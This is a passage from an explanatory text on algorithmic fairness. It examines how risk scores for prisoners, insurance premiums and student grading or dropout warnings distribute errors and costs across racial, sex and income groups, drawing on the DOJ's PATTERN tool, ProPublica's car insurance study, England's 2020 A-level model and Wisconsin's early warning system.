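The Justice Department has revised PATTERN several times. NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, a news summary, reports that NPR found mistakes that put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category. The department rebuilt the tool with corrected data and adopted version 1.3 in 2022. The attorney general also moved the general scale's cut points that year, which reduced the racial gap in who was flagged. The scores still overstate Black prisoners' risk relative to white prisoners', and the National Institute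 of Justice found that this disparity had grown since the previous year's release group. Officials hope to have the tool predict reconviction instead of rearrest, but they don't yet know whether they can get the data. Version 1.3 was still the latest in January 2026.

The department's 2025 inventory of its AI systems describes PATTERN as "agentic AI" in use since July 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. That label is odd because PATTERN is a points table. According to GAO, staff press a button and software fills in the points from prison records, and this system dates to 2021.

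### Who bears the errors under each rule?

The National Institute of Justice also published how many people in each category reoffended, so readers can estimate the effect of different rules. The simplest comparison is between the 14,750 Black men and 10,869 white men, using the general scale alone.

A calibrated rule flags everyone whose actual risk is above the same threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, it flags men rated medium or high in both groups, because 55 percent of medium-rated Black men and 63 percent of medium-rated white men reoffended. PATTERN already flags these men. The other two rules below flag the same white men but fewer Black men, by flagging all Black men rated high and a random share of those rated medium. A higher cut point would be slightly more accurate than a random choice.

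| Group and rule | Flagged | Flagged, did not reoffend | Not flagged, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, all three rules | 4,130 (38%) | 1,172 (19%) | 1,736 (37%) |
| Black men, same 50 percent threshold | 8,709 (59%) | 2,994 (41%) | 1,662 (23%) |
| Black men, equal shares flagged | 5,605 (38%) | 1,606 (22%) | 3,378 (46%) |
| Black men, equal false positive rates | 5,143 (35%) | 1,399 (19%) | 3,633 (49%) |

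The first rule harms Black prisoners who would not reoffend. It gives the higher rating to 2,994 of them, more than twice the number of white men wrongly given it. Equal false positive rates would give the lower rating to 1,595 of these men, but also to 1,971 more men who reoffended. This would harm possible victims, though less than one might expect from that number, because a lower rating brings release forward by months and nearly all of these men would get out eventually. Many of the new arrests were also for non-violent offences.

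A rule that equalizes false positive rates leaves all 2,087 medium-rated white men flagged, while about five in six medium-rated Black men lose their flag. The 771 medium-rated white men who did not reoffend could fairly complain that they faced a stricter threshold. Part of the difference is justified, because a medium rating overstates a Black man's risk relative to a white man's. But the rule overcorrects, since it flags a smaller share of Black men than of white men even though more of the Black men reoffended.

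The authority could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging more white men, but this would not benefit any Black prisoner. It would have to flag about 43 percent of the white men rated low risk, including 1,336 who did not reoffend and 638 who did.

With a threshold of 60 percent, the calibrated rule would burden white men more. It would still flag medium-rated white men but not medium-rated Black men, whose risk is 55 percent. In total, it would flag 30 percent of Black men and 38 percent of white men, with false positive rates of 15 and 19 percent. The reversal is this large partly because there are only four categories, but it shows that much of a calibrated rule's outcome depends on the threshold someone chooses.

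On the violence scale, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence, so calibrating that scale by race would raise Black men's scores, while calibrating the other scale would lower them. A prisoner needs a low rating on both, so the combined effect is hard to predict. The counts above also include many people whose offences made them ineligible for the credits. Only 57 percent of the men were eligible.

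The same trade-offs would apply to TIGER, but nobody can fill in the table for Louisiana without published error rates by group. The stakes for each prisoner are higher there, because a wrong flag rules out parole for as long as the rating stands. A prisoner wrongly flagged by PATTERN can lose months of credit but can still petition the warden. If moderate-rated prisoners have, for example, a 40 percent risk of reoffending, refusing all of them parole makes sense only if releasing someone who reoffends is at least 1.5 times as bad as needlessly keeping someone in prison. A legislature could defend that ratio, but it would have to account for holding people most of whom would not have reoffended.

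### What do scores change when officials can ignore them?

Before the 2024 law, members of the Louisiana board could set a score aside. Some never did so when the score was moderate or high, but Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, told ProPublica that he cared more about what prisoners had accomplished. Two prisoners with the same score could get different decisions depending on who sat on the panel, which was also unfair.

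Pennsylvania's parole board began using advisory machine learning forecasts of whether a prisoner would be arrested again and whether the arrest would be for violence. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared decisions made with and without the forecasts in conditions close to a natural experiment. The forecasts apparently had no effect on the overall release rate, but they appeared to change which prisoners the board released. Berk concluded that, on balance, they had led to fewer new arrests for both violent and non-violent crimes. If that is right, the best argument for a score is that it can reduce reoffending without keeping more people in prison. Because the assignment was not truly random, other differences between the cases could explain part of the result.

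Kentucky's results were less encouraging. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Stevenson, the economist who criticised TIGER's inputs, studied more than one million criminal cases from before and after it. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. After allowing for different trends across the state's regions, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. Other changes over the same period could have affected these results, but it's hard to see how they would hide the large drop in detention that supporters had expected.

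Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, the points table described earlier, in a randomly chosen set of cases and not in the rest. In the first 1,891 cases analysed, seeing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences. Random assignment makes this the most reliable of the three designs, but early results from one county can't rule out modest effects, especially within small groups.

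In Kentucky and Dane County, risk scores had less effect than their supporters or critics expected. An auditor could not have predicted from a tool's false positive rates alone how many people its use would keep in jail.

In Louisiana, a moderate risk score now rules out parole, but a low score doesn't guarantee it, because a single panel member can block release. In July 2025, two of the three members on a panel voted to parole Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, and the third member's vote kept him in prison. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* examines whether parole decisions in New York were too strict as well as too lenient. It predicts new arrests among people paroled there from 2012 to 2015 and estimates the consequences of decisions that do not follow risk, including refusals of low-risk prisoners. Nobody knows how the refused prisoners would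 have behaved if released, so these estimates depend on their resembling the people the board released. A state could still use the same kind of score to question a refusal.

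## Who pays more when insurers price by predicted risk?

An insurer's premiums together have to cover its customers' claims, so if it charges one group less, another group has to pay more or the owners earn less. The argument over fair premiums is therefore about how to divide the cost of those claims.

### Paying for one's own risk, or sharing the cost

Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person's premium should equal that person's expected claims. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, call it the traditional benchmark for insurance prices. Under the rival principle, solidarity, people share the cost whatever their risk. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, give the example of private health insurance in Ireland, where everyone on the same plan pays the same premium regardless of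 health.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 men with expected claims of $600 each and 100 women with expected claims of $400 each. Under actuarial fairness, men pay $600 and women pay $400. Under solidarity, everyone pays $500, so each woman pays a cross-subsidy of $100 towards the men's claims. In any insurance, people who have no accident pay for those who do, but nobody knows beforehand who will have one. With a cross-subsidy, the insurer can predict which group will pay for the other.

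Cross-subsidies can lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave because they pay more than they cost to insure. If 50 of the women cancel, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to $533. At that price more women have reason to leave, and if all of them do, the men pay $600 anyway. This is less likely if the law requires everyone to buy insurance and every insurer to follow the same pricing rule, because customers then have no cheaper option.

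Supporters of actuarial fairness say careful people should not pay for reckless ones. This is a good argument for charging more after a speeding conviction, but a poor one for charging more for an inherited disease. Canada, for example, prohibits discrimination based on genetic test results (Miao and Pesenti, 2026, *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*).

Actuarial fairness also does not specify which facts an insurer should use. The woman in the example has expected claims of $400 if the insurer knows her sex and $500 if it does not. Each figure is an accurate average for a different group she belongs to, which is the reference class problem again. Most US states nevertheless passed laws based on actuarial fairness soon after insurers agreed to state regulation in the 1940s. These laws define unfair discrimination as price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected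 losses and expenses", according to ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*.

### The criteria applied to prices

Independence means that every group pays the same average premium, and its strict form requires the whole distribution of premiums to match across groups. Sufficiency means that people who pay the same premium have the same average claims, whatever their group. A rough check for sufficiency is to divide each group's claims by its premiums. If men pay $600 and women pay $400, both groups claim one dollar per dollar of premium. If everyone pays $500 instead, men claim $1.20 per dollar and women claim 80 cents.

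The two criteria conflict for the same reason as before. If each group's premiums match its claims, groups with different average claims must pay different average premiums. Cost is a better label here than in the hospital tool, which used it to measure health, because cost is what an insurer has to cover.

Separation would require people with the same claims to face the same premiums, whatever their group. It suits insurance poorly because most drivers claim nothing in a given year, and they include both safe drivers and risky ones who were lucky. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, say that separation and sufficiency are both hard to use when claims and premiums are amounts of money, so actuarial research mostly relies on independence.

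Independence also has the practical drawback that two insurers could use identical price lists but only one satisfy it, because their customers differ. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, think this would be hard to explain and accept.

### What a price reveals when it leaves out sex

Now suppose the insurer may not use sex but does know each customer's job. Men still cost $600 and women $400, whatever their job. Half the customers have job 1, where 90 percent are men, and half have job 2, where 10 percent are men. An insurer that simply drops sex from its model will charge each job its average cost:

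Job 1: 0.9 × $600 + 0.1 × $400 = $580

Job 2: 0.1 × $600 + 0.9 × $400 = $420

The job has no effect on anyone's risk. It changes the price only because it helps the insurer guess a customer's sex. Actuaries call this proxy discrimination.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, propose a way to remove the guess. The insurer first estimates the cost of every combination of job and sex. For each job, it then averages the men's and women's costs using the same weights for every job, usually the shares of men and women among all its customers:

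price(job) = cost(job, man) × share of men overall + cost(job, woman) × share of women overall

Half of all customers are men, so both jobs pay 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $400 = $500.

| Customers | Share of all customers | Expected claims | Price that omits sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in job 1 | 45% | $600 | $580 | $500 |
| Women in job 1 | 5% | $400 | $580 | $500 |
| Men in job 2 | 5% | $600 | $420 | $500 |
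| Women in job 2 | 45% | $400 | $420 | $500 |

Under the first price, women in job 1 paid $180 more than they cost because most of their colleagues are men, so they had the best reason to complain. The new price saves them $80. But it also saves $80 for the men in job 1, who were already paying slightly less than they cost, and it charges the women in job 2 an extra $80. On average, women's premiums rise from $436 to $500 and men's fall from $564 to $500. Despite its name, the "discrimination-free" method helps whichever sex claims more in this example, which is not necessarily the disadvantaged group. Lindholm and colleagues say that it is not meant to correct historical or current injustices.

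Men and women pay the same on average here only because the job itself doesn't affect risk. Suppose job 1 is more dangerous and adds $100 to anyone's expected claims. The discrimination-free prices are then $600 for job 1 and $500 for job 2. Men pay $590 on average and women $510, because more men do the dangerous job. The method allows this difference, which violates independence.

The correction can also change how much an insurer charges for a real risk such as smoking. In an invented portfolio from the 2022 paper, 85 percent of smokers are women, and women claim more often than men. An insurer that ignores sex finds 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker, a 30 percent difference that is partly due to sex. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184, a difference of 9 percent.

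These prices would bring in about 1 percent less than the portfolio's claims, so the insurer would have to raise all its prices slightly or adjust the weights. A more serious obstacle is that the insurer needs to know its customers' sex to calculate a price that doesn't depend on it. Boonen and colleagues report that many insurers in the European Union (EU) have stopped collecting this data because they are not allowed to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold a deliberately blurred version of the data and help to train the model.

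Accuracy also falls, mostly because of the ban on using sex. In an invented health portfolio in *What is fair?*, the average squared error is 100 when the insurer uses sex, 197 when it leaves sex out, and 218 with discrimination-free prices. A regulator that has already accepted the ban's effect on accuracy would give up fairly little more by requiring discrimination-free prices.

### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

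A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from using sex to set premiums, but let member states exempt insurers whose data showed that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. The ban took full effect on December 21, 2012. It cost young women money on car insurance, for which they had been paying less than young men, but benefited women buying a pension annuity, who had been getting a lower yearly income than men because women live longer.

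Under the ruling, a man and a woman with otherwise identical files pay the same, but men and women may still pay different amounts on average. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep using factors that are correlated with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, as long as they are risk factors in their own right. Lindholm and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Guillén, who suggested that insurers could use factors highly correlated with sex as proxies for it.

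Some British insurers may have done so. In a 2015 paper, *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"*, the economist Stephen McDonald compared car insurance quotes from before and after the ban. For young drivers, McDonald found signs that quotes had risen in jobs held mostly by men relative to jobs held mostly by women. The $580 and $420 prices above follow the same pattern. An insurer need not have intended this, since any model fitted without sex will give more weight to whatever predicts sex. Quotes for a selection of jobs don't measure what the average man or woman ended up paying.

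### Car premiums in minority neighbourhoods

Race has long played a part in insurance pricing. In 1940 the insurer Travelers refused to cover the car of Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, saying that he lived in a "congested area", which was Harlem. In the 1960s, as insurers stopped asking applicants for their race, MetLife began dividing cities into areas and applying stricter criteria in the minority ones. Most US car insurers still base premiums partly on where a customer keeps the car.

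In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports tested whether differences in risk could explain the premiums in minority neighbourhoods. They asked every state for claims data by zip code and got it from four: California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They compared the average payout per insured car in each zip code with the premiums that large insurers quoted there for liability cover. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains that the main quotes were all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean driving record and excellent credit, with only her address changed.

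In East Garfield Park, a Chicago neighbourhood where most residents belong to minorities, insurers paid out $172 a year per car. In Lake View, a largely white neighbourhood in the same city, they paid out $216. Geico Casualty quoted the teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View, so the quote was higher where payouts were lower. Payouts came to 42 cents per dollar of premium in East Garfield Park and 64 cents in Lake View. These ratios are not Geico's own results, because the payouts cover all drivers and nearly all insurers.

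In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10 percent more in minority zip codes than in white ones with similar payouts. So did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, though in those three states the gap appeared only where payouts were high.

The Insurance Information Institute, a trade group that represents many insurers, replied that insurers do not collect information about race or discriminate by race. This shows at most that they satisfy fairness through unawareness, and ProPublica had not accused them of using race directly. California's insurance department made the stronger objection that one insurer's losses in a zip code may differ a lot from the average for all insurers. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. The gap for one Nationwide subsidiary was 21 percent using Nationwide's losses, compared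 with 14 percent using the state's figures. This weakens the objection for Nationwide but leaves it open for the other insurers.

Another weakness of the payout data is that in Illinois, Missouri and Texas they include claims on policies with higher limits, while the quotes are all for the same amount of cover. If people in white neighbourhoods tend to buy more cover, payouts there will look high relative to the quotes, and the racial gap will look larger than it is. California's figures are adjusted for this, and a smaller share of insurers there had large gaps. But California also regulates premiums more strictly, so either the adjustment or the regulation could explain the difference.

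Regulation does seem to narrow price gaps in Chicago. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. Allstate Indemnity charged 42 percent more in minority zip codes across Illinois, but only 1.5 percent more within Chicago. Eight of the 34 insurers still had gaps above 10 percent in the city, possibly because the law lets them vary the price of property damage cover.

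Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reanalysed the Illinois quotes. The average quote was $482 in minority zip codes and $356 in white ones. That is 35 percent higher, while payouts were 12 percent higher. If premiums had risen in proportion to payouts, the minority average would have been about $397, so payouts do not explain about $85 of the gap. After they adjusted for payouts and for whether a zip code was in Chicago, every insurer still charged more in minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year. The reanalysis confirms ProPublica's arithmetic but shares the weaknesses of its data, because it uses the same quotes and payouts.

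ProPublica compared error rates when it studied COMPAS, but a year later it judged insurers by a different standard. It accepted that riskier neighbourhoods may pay more, and objected that minority neighbourhoods paid more than their risk explained. An insurer whose premiums exactly matched each area's risk would have passed this test, which is close to sufficiency, the kind of test Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS.

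Passing a test of actuarial fairness would not have made insurance affordable. ProPublica also found that quotes came to 11 percent of household income in zip codes where most residents belong to minorities and 5 percent in mostly white ones, while the US Treasury's limit for affordable car insurance is 2 percent. An objection to the 11 percent figure itself is an appeal to solidarity, because even actuarially fair premiums take a larger share of a smaller income.

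### Credit scores and the price of loyalty

The imaginary teacher had excellent credit, so her quotes could not show what people with poor credit pay. Many US insurers use credit-based insurance scores, which use facts such as late payments and debt to predict claims. A 2007 Federal Trade Commission report to Congress found that the scores predict car insurance claims, and that Black and Hispanic people are much more likely than others to have low scores. The scores also predicted claims within each racial group, so they were not merely a stand-in for race.

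A credit score therefore differs from the job in the earlier example, where the whole price difference came from guessing the customer's sex. Discrimination-free pricing would remove only the part of a credit surcharge that comes from guessing race, and Black customers would probably still pay more on average. Whether that is fair depends on whether people should pay for a risk that may reflect low income or past discrimination. Hellman's objection to compounding injustice applies here as much as it does to parole.

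Some price differences do not reflect risk. Some insurers raise premiums for customers who are unlikely to shop around, a practice called price optimisation. Maryland banned it in 2014 as unfairly discriminatory, and more than a dozen states have limited it. ProPublica reported in 2017 that Allstate was using it in at least 24 states, though the company said it based prices on the likelihood of loss. Nobody had studied how price optimisation affects minority neighbourhoods. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that it can undo fairness corrections, because an insurer may correct its estimate of a customer's risk and then charge a price that departs from that estimate. They therefore prefer to test the quotes customers receive.

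### Colorado's rules

Colorado has gone further than most US states in regulating how insurers use data. Its 2021 law, Senate Bill 21-169, prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It also requires insurers that use outside consumer data or algorithms to check whether these lead to unfair outcomes. The state's insurance regulator first wrote governance rules for life insurers and extended them in 2025 to private car and health insurers. These rules cover how a company oversees and documents its models, but do not specify which figures must be equal across groups.

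A separate 2023 draft covers life insurance underwriting and proposes testing whether premiums differ by 5 percent or more between racial groups after allowing for accepted risk factors. Huang and Hooker were still working from this draft in 2026. They call its criterion conditional demographic parity because it requires equal average premiums only among people who are alike in the accepted factors.

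The result depends heavily on which factors are accepted. If none are, the criterion is ordinary independence. Boonen and colleagues' definitions imply that if every factor the insurer uses except the protected characteristic is accepted, any formula that omits the characteristic will pass. The $580 and $420 prices would pass if job is an accepted factor, because men and women in the same job pay the same. They would fail if it is not, because men pay $564 on average and women pay $436.

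Whether an insurer fails also depends on how large a gap the test permits. Huang and Hooker applied both the 5 percent limit from Colorado's draft and the looser 80 percent rule to the 34 Illinois insurers, and all of them failed the combined test. But USAA Casualty, which charged about 9.5 percent more in minority zip codes, failed only because of the 5 percent limit.

### Why tests for proxies and for parity disagree

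Lindholm and colleagues proved in *What is fair?* that an insurer can charge equal average premiums and still use proxies. A change to the job example shows how. Suppose job 1 is safer than job 2, so anyone's expected claims are $160 lower in job 1. Men still cost $200 more than women in the same job.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Average for men | Average for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, men | $440 | $600 | $456 | |
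| Expected claims, women | $240 | $400 | | $384 |
| Price that omits sex | $420 | $420 | $420 | $420 |
| Discrimination-free price | $340 | $500 | $356 | $484 |

The price that omits sex is $420 for everyone, so it satisfies independence, but it still uses job as a proxy for sex. People in job 1 have earned a $160 discount and don't get it because most of them are men, which raises the model's predicted cost for that job. Removing the proxy gives them the discount, but women then pay $128 more than men on average, although they cost less to insure. Neither price would satisfy a regulator who required both equal average prices for men and women and the removal of proxies.

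Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, find a similar mismatch between two things a regulator could measure. The first is how much the mix of protected groups differs between an insurer's price classes, which shows how much a customer's class reveals about their group. The second is how far premiums must depart from individual risk to achieve a chosen average effect for each group. Two sets of price classes can score the same on the first measure and need very different departures on the second, so limiting how much the classes reveal doesn't determine how far premiums must depart from risk to treat the groups equally.

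Tests on real prices also give conflicting results. Huang and Hooker's proxy test compares two regressions for each insurer. Both predict quotes from a zip code's average payouts and whether it is in Chicago, but only the second also uses whether most residents belong to minorities. The test flags an insurer if adding this variable changes the estimated effect of payouts by more than 10 percent and the change is statistically significant. With the usual formula for significance, the test flags no insurers, because the formula treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same quotes. With a corrected formula, it flags 16 of the 34 insurers. The other 18 pass, although they fail the parity test.

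The test can flag an insurer with a small racial gap and not flag one with a larger gap. USAA Casualty is flagged with a gap of $35 a year, while State Farm Mutual, whose gap works out at about $92, is not. Adding the minority variable to the regression changes the estimated effect of payouts on quotes by the racial gap times a number that is the same for all 34 insurers, because they all quoted for the same zip codes. The test divides this change by the effect of payouts on the insurer's quotes, so an insurer whose quotes barely respond to payouts can exceed the 10 percent threshold even with a small racial gap.

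The test would also miss the simplest kind of proxy. With the original prices of $580 and $420, job matters only as a clue to sex. Job fully explains these prices, so adding sex to the regression changes nothing and the test finds no proxy. It would find one if the regressions predicted claims instead of quotes, because job 1 would seem to add $160 to a customer's claims when sex was left out and nothing once it was included. To run that version for race, a regulator would need each customer's claims and their known or estimated race, and US insurers say they don't ask customers their race.

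## Who loses when an algorithm grades or places students?

In education, a prediction can determine a student's grade, trigger a warning to a teacher or put the student in a remedial course. In August 2020, England used predictions to give students A-level grades for exams they had not sat, and scrapped the system four days later.

### How England calculated grades without exams

A-levels are the exams that decide most English university places, and students usually take them at 18. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, and asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep results similar to earlier years. The model worked subject by subject in each school, as Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes:

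1. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got, and ranked their students in the subject from best to worst.
2. The model started from the grades that the school's students had got in the subject over the previous three years.
3. It adjusted those results if this year's students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams that English students take at 16.
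4. It gave out the adjusted set of grades in the teachers' rank order.
5. Exam boards moved the grade boundaries nationally, to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction.

The adjustment in step 3 is a short formula. Let *c* be the share of the school's past students who got a certain grade or better. National data on how GCSE results relate to A-level results give a predicted share for those past students, *p*, and for the current ones, *q*. This year's share is then

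*c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

where *r* is the share of students whose GCSE records the exam boards could match, this year or in earlier years, whichever is lower. The formula does not contain the teachers' grades. In a class of ordinary size, only their ranking counted.

Suppose a school with weak past results has 20 students in a subject this year, all with GCSE records, so *r* is 1. The numbers are invented.

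| Grade or better | Past results (*c*) | Predicted, past students (*p*) | Predicted, this year (*q*) | Model's share | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| A | 0% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 3 |
| C | 40% | 50% | 55% | 45% | 9 |
| D | 75% | 80% | 85% | 80% | 16 |
| E | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 19 |

The teachers rank Amina first and expect her to get an A*, the top grade. But under the model, only 2 percent of the class can get an A or better. In a class of 20, that is 0.4 of a student, which rounds to zero, so Amina gets a B. The national adjustment in step 5 might have raised her grade, to an A at most. Her excellent GCSEs barely help, because the model uses them only to describe the class as a whole. The student ranked last fails, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass.

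Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because a handful of past results is a poor basis for a prediction. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry of the past years:

*H* = 1 / (0.5 / this year's entry + 0.5 / past entry)

The model used the teachers' grades unchanged when *H* was below 5, gave them no weight when *H* was above 15, and blended them with its own prediction in between. A school that entered three students every year had an *H* of 4.5, so its students received their teachers' grades. With eight students a year, *H* was 12 and the teachers' grades had a weight of 30 percent, and with more than ten they had no weight. Amina would have kept her A* if her school had entered three students in her subject every year.

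### Who lost grades and who gained them

The model lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.2 percent. About 25,000 grades fell by two or more.

Ofqual had to lower many of the teachers' grades to keep them comparable with other years. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2 percent in 2019 to 37.7 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. But Ofqual could not tell which students had been overrated just from knowing that teachers were too generous overall, and its model estimated this largely from the school's past results.

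The share of A and A* grades still rose slightly, to 27.6 percent, and the rise was very uneven:

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* under the model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

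The exception for small classes probably explains much of this, since private schools tend to have small classes and sixth-form colleges large ones. In Latin, 72 percent of schools had so few students taking the subject that the teachers' grades stood, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In mathematics, only 9 percent of schools had so few students, and the share of A* grades was 0.2 points above the prediction.

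Ofqual had foreseen the problem. It considered offsetting the generosity by marking everyone else down further, but decided that this would harm students in large classes in absolute terms. That reasoning is fair for the grades themselves but weaker for university admission, where students compete for limited places and can lose an offer because of someone else's inflated grade.

After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on August 17. Each student got the teachers' grade, or the model's if it was higher.

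Ofqual argued that standardising had narrowed the advantage that teachers' grades alone would have given private schools. The final results support this, but only just. Once teachers' grades had replaced the model's, about 61 percent of private schools' entries got an A or A*, compared with about 33 percent of comprehensives', a gap of roughly 28 percentage points. Under the model the gap was 27 points, slightly smaller than with teachers' grades but larger than the 24 points in the 2019 exams.

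In November 2020 Ofqual published a further study, *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, which found no evidence that either the calculated grades or the final ones were systematically biased against students from disadvantaged backgrounds or with protected characteristics. The model passed this kind of test even though it had caused so much anger.

### Stable groups and misjudged individuals

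Ofqual had the modest aim that its model "should not widen (or for that matter narrow) existing attainment gaps", and the model did well by that standard. The share of A and A* grades rose from 20.0 percent in 2019 to 21.0 percent under the model among the most deprived third of students, and from 27.6 to 28.3 percent among the least deprived third. It rose from 16.4 to 17.7 percent for Black students and from 24.7 to 25.5 percent for white students.

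This stability is close to automatic, because if every school gets roughly its old results and takes in roughly the same kinds of students, every group gets roughly its old results too. The test resembles independence, except that it compares each group's share of top grades with that group's earlier share instead of requiring all groups to have the same share. It isn't a good measure of errors for individual students. Suppose ten weak schools have 20 students each, and Amina is the only one of the 200 who would have earned an A*. If a model gives her a B and gives nobody an A*, her grade is two grades too low, but the group's share of A* grades is only half a percentage point too low.

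Separation would be a more revealing test because it compares the results of students who deserved the same grade. But nobody can apply it to the 2020 grades, since the exams that would have shown what students deserved never took place.

The model looks worse when its grades are compared with the teachers' grades. According to Ofqual's figures, replacing the teachers' grades with the model's cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points among the most deprived third of students and by 8.3 points among the least deprived. Whether poorer students lost more than they should have depends on whether their teachers were more optimistic. The comparison with 2019 suggests they were, on average, but a student whose teacher had graded accurately could still have received too low a grade from the model.

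Ofqual could check accuracy only by running the model on 2019, when it knew the real results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model came within one grade for more than 90 percent of students. This is a lenient standard, because giving every student in 2019 a B would have met it for 68 percent of them, and a student who needed an A for university and got a B would count as a success. In every subject, the model gave the exact grade to fewer than 80 percent of students. The test also assumed that teachers had ranked their students perfectly, and the figure of 51 subjects leaves out schools with fewer than ten entries.

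In biology, one of the subjects Ofqual examined closely, predictions were also less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual said this was no sign of disadvantage because the errors were unbiased, meaning that grades that were too high and too low balanced out. But a student whose grade is too low isn't helped by a classmate whose grade is too high. If errors are more common at these schools, their students face a greater risk of a wrong grade, even when the average is right.

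### Wisconsin's false alarms

An early warning system tells staff which students may drop out, and the staff decide what to do. Wisconsin's education department ran one from 2012 to 2023 for students in grades 6 to 9, most of them aged 11 to 15. It used more than 40 facts about each student, including race and family income, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

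The score was the student's estimated chance of graduating from high school on time, so a higher score was better. The "high risk" flag counted as the positive result, so a false positive was a student who was flagged but graduated on time.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in *False Alarm* (2023) that the label was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. Much of this error comes from the threshold. The system labelled students high risk when their chance of graduating fell below 78.5 percent, so it flagged many students it rated more likely than not to graduate. By the formula for setting thresholds, acting on a risk of 21.5 percent makes sense if missing a future dropout is about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is much easier to accept if a flag means extra tutoring than if it means that teachers expect less of a child.

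In a 2021 internal analysis obtained by The Markup, Wisconsin found that the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The Markup described this rate as the share of flagged students who graduated on time. A gap that large would be surprising under that definition, because Black students in Wisconsin graduate on time less often than white students, so flags on them should be right more often. The figure makes more sense as a false positive rate, the share of on-time graduates whom the system had flagged. If so, it is the same kind of gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS, but larger.

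In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. This does not contradict The Markup's findings, since a tool can rank students well and still flag far too many of them.

Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether the flags had helped anyone by comparing students just above and below the threshold, who were otherwise much alike. The flags may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data could not rule out that they had no effect. The researchers also argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only students' schools and districts. Dropping out is so concentrated in poor places that a student's school is nearly as useful for targeting help as a personal score.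 This approach would not label individual children or require data on their race.

Liu and colleagues point out that the state gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores, which may be one reason for the weak effect. They add that the state did not systematically record what schools did in response. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Faria and colleagues in which a warning system did reduce chronic absence and course failure. Staff in that experiment followed a set procedure for choosing and monitoring support, which Wisconsin's schools did not have.

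### Who goes unnoticed after a fairness adjustment?

If a flag does bring help, the students with the strongest complaint are those who struggle but are never flagged. In *Fairness Theatre* (September 2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues counted these students at a public college in Ontario. Like many colleges, the college uses an outside company's prediction system and can adjust the scores but not the model.

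The study used the records of 168,550 students in their first semester. The researchers also had no access to the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They tried six published methods for making its predictions fairer and checked the results on 42,138 students whose records they had not used in training.

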